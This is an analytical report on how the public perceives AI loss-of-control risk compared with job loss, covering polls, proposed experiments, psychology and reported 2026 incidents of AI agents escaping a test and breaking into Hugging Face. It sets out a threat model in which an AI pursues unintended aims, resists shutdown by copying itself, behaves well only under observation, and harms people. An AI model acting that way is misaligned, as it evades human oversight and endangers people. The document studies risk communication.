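| Label | "AI could replace human workers on a large scale." | "AI systems could act outside human control, and people could be unable to stop them." |
| Label and consequence | "Many of these workers might never find another job." | "Many people could die." |
| Label, consequence and example | "For example, an insurer could give all its claims to an AI system and dismiss the 900 people who handled them." | "For example, an AI system that runs a power grid could ignore an order to stop and cut off the electricity to hospitals." |

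The middle version, which says that people could die but gives no example, is necessary because an example of loss of control usually conveys that fact too. If researchers compared only the label with the example, they couldn't tell whether readers changed their minds because of the concrete details or because they learned that people could die. The shorter versions would include neutral sentences about AI to keep reading times equal.

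One badly chosen example could determine the result, so the researchers should write perhaps five for each risk and give each participant one at random. They should first ask other people whether the examples for the two risks are about equally easy to picture and believe. Otherwise, the result might only reflect that the unemployment examples were more vivid or believable.

After reading, participants would first describe in their own words what they had imagined. Then they would answer the same questions about each risk:

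- In how many of 100 possible versions of the next 20 years does this happen?
- If it happened, how bad would it be, from 0 to 10?
- If it happened, how many people would die as a result?
- How worried are you about it?

The questions should repeat the label word for word in every group, so that someone who has read about the power grid doesn't estimate only the chance of a blackout. A scale that stops at 10 can hide large differences in severity, so participants could also say which of the two outcomes would be worse, and how many times worse. The researchers would also need to ask participants whether the idea was new to them. A second questionnaire two weeks later would show whether any change had lasted.

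The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that ratings of severity have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and that 4,500 people take part, slightly fewer than in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment of June 2024. About 1,500 people would then see each version of each text, and the margin of error on the effect of adding an example would be

1.96 × 2.5 × √(1/1,500 + 1/1,500) ≈ 0.18 points.

The margin would be about 0.25 points for the difference between the example's effect on loss of control and its effect on job loss. With 400 people, as in the Clearer Thinking study, these margins would be more than three times as wide.

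Because everyone rates both risks, the researchers could also count how many people rank loss of control above unemployment under each combination of texts. If that share rises when people read "Many people could die", and adding the power grid example doesn't raise it further, then people had lacked information that one plain sentence could supply. If the share rises only with the example, and the likelihood ratings rise while the severity ratings stay the same, the example may have distorted people's judgement.

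## Why it is hard to convey that loss of control could kill people

Many people don't seem to associate "losing control of AI" with anyone dying. They may think of companies and governments using AI in ways that ordinary people have no say in. Others think of *The Terminator* and find the idea that AI could kill people absurd. The two groups need different explanations, because only the second has considered that people might die.

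### What people hear in the phrase

In an online discussion of political canvassing in 2026, one participant argued that voters resent AI mainly because of what employers, large firms and governments do with it. On this view, voters take "loss of control" to mean that they can't influence these institutions. Someone else said that people mostly ask whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will become Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films. These are impressions from people with an interest in the subject, and nobody counted the answers.

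There is firmer evidence that Americans connect control with their own lives. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. In the survey, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control, up from 55% a year earlier. A British participant quoted in *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey, expressed a similar feeling about AI: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

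Pew also asked people who considered the risks of AI high to explain why in their own words. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, a chapter of the same report, 17% of them (about 10% of all adults) mentioned people's ability to control AI. The loss of human skills and connections was mentioned by 27%. The one answer about control that Pew quotes comes from a man in his sixties who expects society to regulate AI too slowly. He foresees upheaval for everyone but doesn't mention AI that people can't stop, or any deaths. Pew's category could include answers about slow regulation as well as answers about unstoppable or deadly AI, and the report doesn't separate them.

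Some people do connect control with death. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found that chatbot users' posts about autonomy and control often contain the words "extinction" and "threat". One user was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk. Other posts were about personal autonomy, or about future systems that might use people instead of helping them. People who post about their fears are hardly typical, but even they used "control" to mean several things.

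*101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, a face-to-face survey of 101 people in New York and New Jersey, gives an example of how the word "control" can be misunderstood. The interviewer originally asked about politicians who support "controls on developing more powerful AI", and at least one person thought this meant politicians getting control of the AI systems themselves. The survey also reports that once the interviewer had explained what superhuman AI was, almost everyone worried about it becoming too powerful to control. A few people refused to answer a question about developing it because they thought it was impossible.

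Films also come up often. In the focus groups that Engagious held in August 2026, participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script gave them some encouragement, because it already included a concession that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, note that some people regard AI and robots as the same thing. They suggest that fears of a takeover often concern job loss, bias and systems that don't share human values, and that poor knowledge of AI feeds these fears. Their paper interprets other people's research, and its lead author works for an AI company, but their interpretation fits the mixture of meanings in the interviews and posts.

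### What people name as causes of extinction

None of these studies asked people what they picture when they hear that humans could lose control of AI. In a British survey in the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The question did not mention AI.

| Cause | Share who named it |
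|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI or robots | 9% |

In smaller surveys with a similar question, 7% of respondents in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands named AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list to choose from in 2023, about 17% picked AI, although they tended to choose only two causes each. To explain the difference, Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

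Each person could name only three causes, so the 9% who named AI excludes people who think it could cause extinction but rank it fourth or lower. The answers are also more than two years old. Many more people accept the risk when pollsters name it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of US voters called extinction from AI likely. Still, people in the British survey named asteroids almost three times as often as AI, so most people in 2024 did not readily connect AI with everyone dying.

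### From loss of control to deaths

The argument that connects them has four steps:

1. An AI system pursues aims that people did not intend.
2. It resists correction, because correction would keep it from achieving those aims.
3. It gains enough resources to act against people's wishes on a large scale.
4. It harms people, as a means to its aims or as a side effect.

A listener who rejects any of these steps can reject the conclusion. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* collects people's objections to the Center for AI Safety's statement, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In this survey, 31.2% of respondents disagreed with the statement and explained why. One said they had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and "here we are 39 years later".

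Most of those who disagreed didn't object to a particular step. The most common answer, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more. Another 23.4% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, often without giving a reason, and 21.6% thought AI was not yet a threat. But the 8.8% who said that people would stay in control did object to the first two steps.

Several wrote that AI does only what people program it to do, but nobody programmed the agent described earlier to ignore the coin and go to where the coin used to be. A better objection is that developers can often find unintended aims in testing and correct them before they release a system. But a system capable enough to recognise a test might behave well only while it is being watched, and how reliably researchers can detect this is still disputed.

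Other respondents said that AI has no reason to take over because it has no emotions or consciousness. But the argument that AI could take over depends only on a system's actions steering towards an outcome. A chess program, for example, chooses moves that help it win, although it feels nothing about winning.

The natural objection to the second step is that people could just switch the system off, and one respondent admitted not understanding why that wouldn't work. The usual reply is that staying switched on helps with almost any aim, which is the point made earlier that researchers call instrumental convergence. A system that has to design a better battery can't do so after a shutdown, so it might copy itself to other computers before anyone shuts it down.

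Instrumental convergence is unfamiliar even to many specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of it, though 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. One group of experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone in the first group can answer that instrumental convergence applies to systems that plan far ahead, and that developers could build systems for short, narrow tasks that have no reason to preserve themselves. But companies will probably not limit themselves to such systems, because a system that can carry out a long project by itself is worth more to them.

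Two respondents pointed out that AI has no body. It could still act by paying or deceiving people, and through any machine connected to the internet. A harder problem for the third step is that people start with nearly all the resources. They own the power stations and factories, and would presumably notice a computer program trying to seize them. Writers on gradual loss of control answer that AI doesn't need to seize anything if people hand over the power stations and factories because AI runs them more cheaply. A gradual handover makes the step easier to believe, but it also gives people years to change their minds.

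At the last step, people ask why AI would want to kill anyone. An AI system needn't want people dead to kill them. It might kill them because they could switch it off, or because it uses land and energy that they depend on, much as a builder might clear a wood with nothing against the birds in it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways in which AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. Only one of these five categories requires an AI that sets out to kill, and the three in which humans intend the killing may be misuse and involve no loss of control.

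Killing everyone would also be extremely difficult. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans in the many environments they inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The paper also says that some potential catastrophes are large enough to do this. But this difficulty is a much weaker objection to the claim that loss of control could kill *many* people, because a disaster that spared remote islands and mountain villages could still kill billions.

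People may doubt that AI will take many jobs, but they already know that when a household loses a wage, the savings run out, the rent is still due, and the parents argue. Someone who reads "AI could replace millions of workers" can therefore imagine the harm without help. A writer warning about loss of control has to describe the harm and explain how it would come about.

### Whether the argument persuades people

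For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts, a small research group, asked about 500 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, before and after showing each of them one argument. 65% didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised the estimates more than those about AI as a new and hostile agent. This would make sense if people find the early, familiar part of the story easier to believe. However, people also gave one of the highest ratings for compellingness to a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and the dummy's high rating suggests that many answers were close to random.

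An appeal to expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested that it may have sounded reassuring, because it mentioned experts who put the risk at perhaps 5%, while respondents' own estimates averaged 24%. Engagious also had limited success in July 2026 with a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

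The order and balance of the arguments may also matter. In an early round with 40 people, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument, with no replies to them, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. A text can therefore make the same argument look weak by leaving objections unanswered, or strong by giving the answers without the objections.

### An abstract argument or a specific story

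A listener who has followed all four steps still can't picture how a computer program would kill her, so she asks. If the speaker answers that it could order the ingredients of a deadly virus from a laboratory, she replies that laboratories check their orders, and the conversation shifts to how well those checks work. She may leave believing that she has refuted the whole argument, when she has only found a weakness in one example. If the speaker refuses to give an example, she may conclude that he doesn't have one.

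People worried about AI often try to resolve this dilemma with a comparison to chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be very confident that he will lose, even though he can't predict the grandmaster's moves. If he could predict them, he would play as well as the grandmaster. In the same way, people could expect to lose a conflict with a much more capable AI system without knowing how it would win.

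The chess comparison is a good answer to "you can't tell me how, so it can't happen". It doesn't establish that there will be a conflict, because a chess opponent is trying to win by definition, while the first two steps address whether an AI system would oppose people at all. Chess also gives both players equal forces. A grandmaster who starts with only a king and a pawn will usually lose to a beginner who has all his pieces, and people currently have most of the resources. Finally, the comparison doesn't help the listener picture the harm, because losing a chess game doesn't injure anyone.

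Scenarios give readers a concrete picture of how loss of control could kill people. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which follows a fictional AI company as its systems take over more and more of its research. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. Unlike a comparison with chess, the story lets readers see how each event might lead to the next. But they can also dispute every date and decision in it, and the title ties the story to a particular year. As the earlier experiments on conjunctions showed, added details can make such a story seem more likely even though they make it less likely.

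Other readers find the details hard to believe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* "feels" unrealistic to the public and is easy to dismiss, although they didn't test readers' reactions to it. They see a similar problem with films, which help people imagine losing control of AI but do so with heroes and killer robots. People who know these films already picture deaths, so more scenes of destruction wouldn't help them. They need a reason to think it could really happen.

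A real incident can make the danger more believable because nobody can call it fiction. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that participants regarded catastrophic risks as conjecture. In the second, the script replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's model had attacked Hugging Face, and participants no longer found the future dangers implausible. Most of them hadn't heard of the attack. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the account may not explain the whole shift. Nobody died in the attack, so a writer still has to explain how a breach could lead to mass death.

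Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy mainly to answer the question "but how?", and it is a compromise between argument and story. A writer can do the same on a small scale by briefly describing two or three routes to mass death and saying that they are illustrations, so that a reader who finds one silly still has the others. This may not work if a far-fetched example lowers people's estimate of the whole category, as in the question about Sarah and the horses.

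### Psychological barriers

The difficulty may lie more with the audience than with the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigns to focus on everyday harms, suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle with dangers unconnected to their own experience.

The claim about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard experiment. Some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After an unrelated task, both groups rate an essay that praises or criticises their country. According to the theory, those who wrote about death should prefer the patriotic essay more strongly.

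Treger and colleagues tried several times to reproduce such effects and failed. *Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019) repeated a 2001 experiment in which thinking about death had made people prefer an essay on how humans differ from animals, and found no sign of the effect among 128 volunteers. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on the related question of whether the effect of a reminder of death depends on which social norm is prominent at the time. The pooled effect was small to medium, at 0.34 standard deviations. After corrections for unpublished failures and flexible analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, so there may be no effect.

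Even if the theory were sound, it predicts how people rate essays about their country, which is very different from whether they disbelieve a warning about AI. A general reluctance to think about death also cannot explain why the British respondents named climate change and nuclear war so much more often than AI, since all three could kill them.

Lack of precedent explains that difference better. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the public took nuclear war seriously in 1983, when the film *The Day After* showed it on television, partly because two cities had already been destroyed and many viewers remembered the bombing of others. Pandemics had a recent precedent when Rethink Priorities ran its survey. A precedent can also be something people have only heard about. A quarter of the respondents named asteroids and similar events, and although no living person has seen an asteroid devastate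 the Earth, they have all heard about the dinosaurs.

Here Trippenbach and colleagues cite psychological research on the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. This is evidence about memory, and people can remember a warning about AI without believing it.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period. Suppose an AI system's ability on some measure starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After five years it has doubled ten times and reached 1,024. A person who saw it rise from 1 to 2 in the first six months, and expected it to keep gaining 1 every six months, would predict 11. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people tend to make this kind of mistake, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that even highly educated people who know about the mistake still make it.

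Underestimating how fast AI improves might explain why so many of those who disagreed with the extinction statement said "not yet". It has little to do with whether people expect deaths, because a person can underestimate the pace and still know that a powerful system could kill. People may also have good reasons to doubt the forecast, since exponential growth often slows down and a doubling on a test needn't mean a doubling of the danger.

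Numbness to large numbers would instead affect how severe the risk seems. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported that people placed more value on saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000, where they were a smaller share. If people also judge AI risk by share, a warning that "a million people could die" may seem minor next to a world population of about eight billion. Extinction should then seem worst of all, because the share is 100%. The German respondents who rated the destruction of humanity no worse than uncontrollable AI don't fit that pattern.

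In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied this last part of the scale with 2,507 people from Britain and the United States. They compared a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people but allows humanity to recover, and one that kills everyone. Some philosophers think the step from the second outcome to the third is far worse than the step from the first to the second, because it also removes all future generations. Participants thought that extinction should be prevented, but most did not see it as uniquely bad in this sense. More did when asked about the extinction of an animal species, or when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

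So these people did care about extinction, but they appear to have judged the catastrophes mainly by the immediate deaths and suffering, and a disaster that kills most of humanity causes nearly as much of both as extinction would. Loss of control should therefore seem much more severe to readers if a description says that billions of people die than if it says that nobody does. Saying that everyone dies instead may add little, and it introduces a claim that 23.4% of the objectors in the earlier survey rejected outright.

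### One risk in three versions

A writer can separate these problems by adding to the description one part at a time. The three versions below state the same risk, and each keeps the text of the previous one and adds to it.

| Version | Text | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "People could lose control of AI." | Nothing; the answers show what readers already have in mind |
| With a mechanism | "An AI system could develop aims that its makers didn't intend, and copy itself to other computers before they could switch it off." | Likelihood, up or down |
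| With the deaths | "Millions of people could then die, because the system attacks those who try to stop it or takes over the land and energy they live on." | Severity |

Two invented readers, Grace and Owen, estimate how likely a loss of control of AI is in the next 20 years and rate how bad it would be from 0 to 10. Grace takes "loss of control" to be a remark about big companies, and Owen takes it to mean the plot of *The Terminator*.

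| After reading | Grace | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 60%, severity 4 | 1%, severity 10 |
| With a mechanism | 10%, severity 6 | 5%, severity 10 |
| With the deaths | 10%, severity 10 | 5%, severity 10 |

Learning the mechanism makes Owen take the risk more seriously, because he had never heard how a program could escape its makers. It lowers Grace's estimate, because she had thought companies would probably go on using AI without asking her, and now she has to judge something much rarer. The sentence about deaths then changes her view of the severity but not Owen's, since everyone in his film was already in danger.

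If Grace multiplied her two numbers, her score would fall from 2.4 with the label to 1.0 with the full text. A campaigner who measured only her concern might decide that the explanation had failed. But her first answer was about a different subject, and she now understands the risk far better.

The last sentence rightly doesn't change either reader's estimate of likelihood, because it states only that people "could" die. The writer could make that clearer by adding that some losses of control would be mild.

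## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to public opinion

From July 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had entered real organisations' systems without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People regained control, so the attack does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control. But it was a real case of AI exceeding the limits people had set, whereas most of the experiments described earlier used texts written for the experiments.

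If concrete examples raise perceived risk, worry about loss of control should have grown after July. Some polls show more worry in September than before, while at least one shows no change. None of them can establish that the incidents caused any increase.

### The same questions before and after July

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question in the same words, and they seldom do. According to Our World in Data, a research publication, long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, and most surveys capture a single moment.

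YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from September 2026, reports growing worry in Britain. However, many Britons were worried before the incidents became known. In December 2025, 75% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Because so many were already concerned, a later rise might appear mainly as a shift from "somewhat" to "very" concerned.

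British opinion of AI had also been growing slowly more negative for years. The share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to To Thema Online's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on research from King's College London. Some of the increase in worry by September may have been a continuation of that trend.

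Pollsters in the United States have repeated three relevant questions. One is about extinction, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the answers from 2023 and September 2026.

| Question | Earlier answer | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good from AI in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March 2026: about the same | 53% |
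| AI has a negative impact on society (The Straits Times) | August 2026: 36% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 2023: 42% | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 2023: 45% | 44% |

Quinnipiac's question gives the cleanest comparison because it was asked both before and after the disclosures, and the answers hardly changed. But the question is about people's daily lives, and people who read that AI agents attacked a software company may become more afraid of AI in general without expecting it to make their own daily lives worse.

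The three-point rise in the second row comes from Reuters/Ipsos polls. If the August poll was about as large as September's, which had 1,277 respondents, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be chance. The August poll also came after the first disclosures, so it doesn't show what people thought before them. The September figure is the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March, which is some evidence of a rise since then, though probably a small one.

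The 19-point rise among liberals is far too large to be chance. Even with only 250 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be about 9 points. However, the rise took place over roughly three years. If it was steady, only about one point came after July 2026. It might instead have happened suddenly that summer, but we can't tell from two polls three years apart.

It is also odd that conservatives' views didn't change. If people had simply learned from the attack on Hugging Face that AI can escape its limits, both groups would probably have learned it. The two groups may have followed different news, or interpreted the same news through their politics. President Trump favours fast development of AI and has played down fears of extinction, and his supporters may have adopted his view.

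Other earlier polls don't work as baselines. In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so logically at least as many people should be concerned about this as about AI ending the human race. But people who read "a technology" may not think of AI, just as Stanford's doctors may not have thought of appendicitis until it was on their list. Comparing the 41% with the 61% of liberals in September would mix a change of wording with a change of opinion.

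The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) provides a more promising baseline. It asked about 1,300 US adults from a probability-based panel the same core questions about AI in February and March, then asked a similar number from the panel in June and July. The second survey took place around the time of the first disclosures, so a third would show how far opinion had moved since then.

### Single readings from the autumn

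The other autumn polls measured how worried people were, but not how that changed over time. On September 13–15, Public First polled 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian newspaper report on the poll, gives the total as 63%.

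The top two answers add up to 37%, close to the shares who gave strong answers in the Quinnipiac (38%) and ABC (33%) polls. The 63% figure and Quinnipiac's 73% also include people who gave a milder answer.

In Jain's poll of late May and early June, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. The gap between that figure and the 37% doesn't show that fear rose by 10 points, because the polls asked different questions. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might well call that a "significant" risk but would hardly call it "likely". The earlier poll also covered only registered voters.

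In the CBS survey of September 16–18, most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, which is closer to loss of control. CBS News says that views didn't closely follow age or partisanship, which is hard to reconcile with the widening political gap in answers to YouGov's question about the end of humanity. The questions' different subjects may explain some of the difference, since the CBS question could remind people of an AI agent breaking into a company, which they can find believable whatever they think about extinction.

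The polling firm Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults on November 3–6 whether fears of AI getting out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that more than 60% thought them justified, but the figures it gives, 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather", add up to 59%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated, and 10% couldn't say.

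Among Russians over 60, 68% found the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. People can call a fear justified without feeling it, and the Russian question doesn't mention deaths or any particular kind of loss of control. Russian Field's result therefore shows that most Russians took the idea seriously several months after the incidents, but it doesn't show whether they took it less seriously in June.

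### Whether worry about jobs rose too

Worry about jobs can help show whether the incidents themselves affected opinion, because an agent that breaks into a computer system gives people no obvious reason to expect unemployment. If worry about jobs had risen as much as worry about loss of control, the likely explanation would be that people had become more negative about AI in general.

In the United States, fear for jobs seems to have been high and fairly steady. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), based on a survey in mid-May, reports that a majority expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as a majority had over the past year. In September, CBS News again described concern as wide and long-standing. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll had already found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, although workers didn't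 think their own jobs would disappear. This pattern would fit the incidents having raised fear of loss of control but not fear for jobs, but reports of "a majority" wouldn't show a rise from, for example, 55% to 65%.

British figures suggest that worry about work is rising, though not because of the incidents. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of UK adults were worried about employment, up 13 points in a year. The question covered employment in general, and the foundation also mentions redundancies, a slowing labour market and stagnating wages. One in three adults thought AI could put their own job at risk.

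Fear of AI's effect on work was already widespread in Britain before July. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), published in May, found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impact and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Half thought the impact would be worse than a normal recession.

### Why the cause is hard to assign

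Most of the autumn polls came about two months after the first disclosures but only days after a burst of public warnings. In September a researcher at Anthropic, a major rival of OpenAI, resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Then Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, called for slower development, as did Elon Musk. Kommersant reported that Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety questions. People may take a warning more seriously when the speaker gives something up.

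Politicians were arguing about AI in the same weeks. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's close ally Steve Bannon both wanted the federal government to act, while Trump dismissed talk of extinction. Someone polled in mid-September could have become more worried because of any of this, or because of the attack. Quinnipiac's pollsters introduced their results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which covers both the warnings and the incidents.

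The AI companies' warnings probably reached more people than news of the Hugging Face attack did. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Most participants in Engagious's focus groups in August hadn't heard of the attack, so it couldn't have directly changed their minds. Those groups were small, though, and news of the attack kept coming. On the day it reported Politico's results, The Express Tribune also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

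Public worry can also jump when there are warnings but no such attack. YouGov (2023) has regularly asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI. The share suddenly rose by 10 points in 2023, when ChatGPT was in the news and prominent researchers signed the extinction statement. YouGov also presented its September 2026 British results as a response to a week of warnings.

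In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of human deaths were sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people must therefore distrust these leaders but still think this warning is sincere, perhaps because it seems to go against the leaders' interests.

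In September, almost one in four Britons told the pollster Opinium that they had stopped using AI or used it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. But King's College London research covered by To Thema Online had already found 42% deliberately limiting their use, mostly over privacy and security. Some of Opinium's respondents may have cut back earlier for those reasons and named the warnings because the pollster asked about them.

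Even knowing exactly who heard what wouldn't fully separate these causes. If the attack helped persuade company leaders to speak out, it indirectly influenced people who heard their warnings but never read about the attack. A poll on loss of control in August, after the disclosures but before most of the warnings, could have helped. The August Reuters/Ipsos poll was taken in that period, and its 36% was lower than the September figure, but its question was about AI's effect on society as a whole.

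### Intrusion became concrete, but death did not

In October, 73% of the ABC respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The incidents could explain this gap if they made it easier for people to picture AI breaking into a computer system, but not to picture AI killing anyone.

News coverage offers some support for this explanation. The Straits Times mentions the attack as an example of AI's risks to cybersecurity, and two sentences later it mentions researchers who fear the end of humanity. A reader would connect the incident with hacking, and the article doesn't explain how a similar incident could lead to deaths.

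However, hacking would probably have ranked far above extinction even without the incidents. People have known about hackers for decades, and many have had to change a stolen password. Almost everyone would also consider an attack on a computer system much more likely than human extinction. Some of the ABC respondents may have been thinking of criminals.

The fear was already common in surveys from before July. In June 2026, 63% of British adults named a greater chance of experiencing cybercrime as a negative impact of AI, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026). ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 73% of UK respondents were concerned about AI systems being hacked or breached. That concern is about attacks on AI, so the figure matches ABC's only by coincidence.

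A better test is whether the gap between the two worries grew. These invented figures for June show how the same October result could support opposite conclusions:

| | June (invented) | October (ABC) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap grew | Hacking 60%, extinction 28% | Hacking 73%, extinction 33% | +8 points |
| Gap stayed the same | Hacking 72%, extinction 32% | Hacking 73%, extinction 33% | 0 points |

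Only the first row would favour the hypothesis. Even then, a major hack by human criminals over the summer could have widened the gap in the same way.

An experiment like the one proposed earlier would avoid this problem. It would use a short account of the Hugging Face attack instead of the power grid example. If the account raised worry about hacking and loss of control but not about extinction, it would have made intrusion more concrete without bringing death to mind.

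### When experience makes a failure seem less serious

Real failures might also make AI seem less dangerous. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted AI users' complaints on Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, from agents that keep running without making progress to agents that bypass security controls. In July and August 2026, they showed 73 experienced users short scenarios based on these complaints. Each participant rated five kinds of failure and said which ones they had experienced.

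People who had experienced a failure rated its severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, 0.60 points lower than people who hadn't experienced it but thought it plausible, and 0.84 points lower than people who thought it implausible. They were also more willing to delegate work to an agent again. One participant called a failure only "slightly serious" even though they had to discard the agent's changes and redo the job. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users find failures less alarming because they know practical remedies, such as giving clearer instructions and checking more.

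This association has other possible explanations. The statistical model adjusted for differences between the 23 kinds of failure, but within each kind, the cases people had lived through may have been milder than the ones they read about. People who suffered a disaster may have stopped using agents, and so not joined a study of frequent users. Nearly half of the participants were software engineers, who can often undo an agent's mistakes.

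The people who found a failure implausible rated it the most severe, and American voters showed the same pattern for extinction. The failures rated most severe were bypassing security controls, which only 5 of 17 raters had experienced, and exposing private information, which only 1 of 14 had experienced.

Almost nobody in the general public experienced the attack on Hugging Face in this sense. They read about it, as Mittal's participants read about failures they had never experienced, and people often give more weight to a risk they read about than to one they experience. So the study is poor evidence that news of the attack reassured anyone. But as people use agents more, and as companies disclose more break-ins in which nobody dies, the public may come to see AI that exceeds its limits as a nuisance that engineers clean up. People on flood plains made a similar mistake when they assumed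 the largest recent flood was the worst possible.

In that case, the same news could make loss of control seem more likely but less severe. Someone who used to give it a 10% chance and a severity of 10 might now give it a 20% chance and a severity of 5. If her concern is the product of the two, it is still 1, and a pollster who asks only how concerned she is would record no change.

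## Whether job loss or extinction moves people to act

A person can sincerely rate a danger 10 out of 10 and still do nothing about it. Before she signs a petition or calls her representative, she also has to know of something she can do and believe that it might help. A message can raise the risk she perceives without changing that knowledge or belief.

Fortune (2026) objected that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, didn't tell the general public what to do about his warning. He appealed mainly to other AI researchers, and the article's writer still didn't know what to tell a friend who reports on the arts.

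Campaigners disagree about which danger gets people to act. Messages about job loss did better in tests than messages about extinction, but the tests mostly measured what people said they would do.

### Saying yes and signing

Intentions can be a poor guide to actions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Participants could choose one of three petitions on Change.org: one in favour of AI and automation, one for protecting workers from them, and a balanced one. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said yes.

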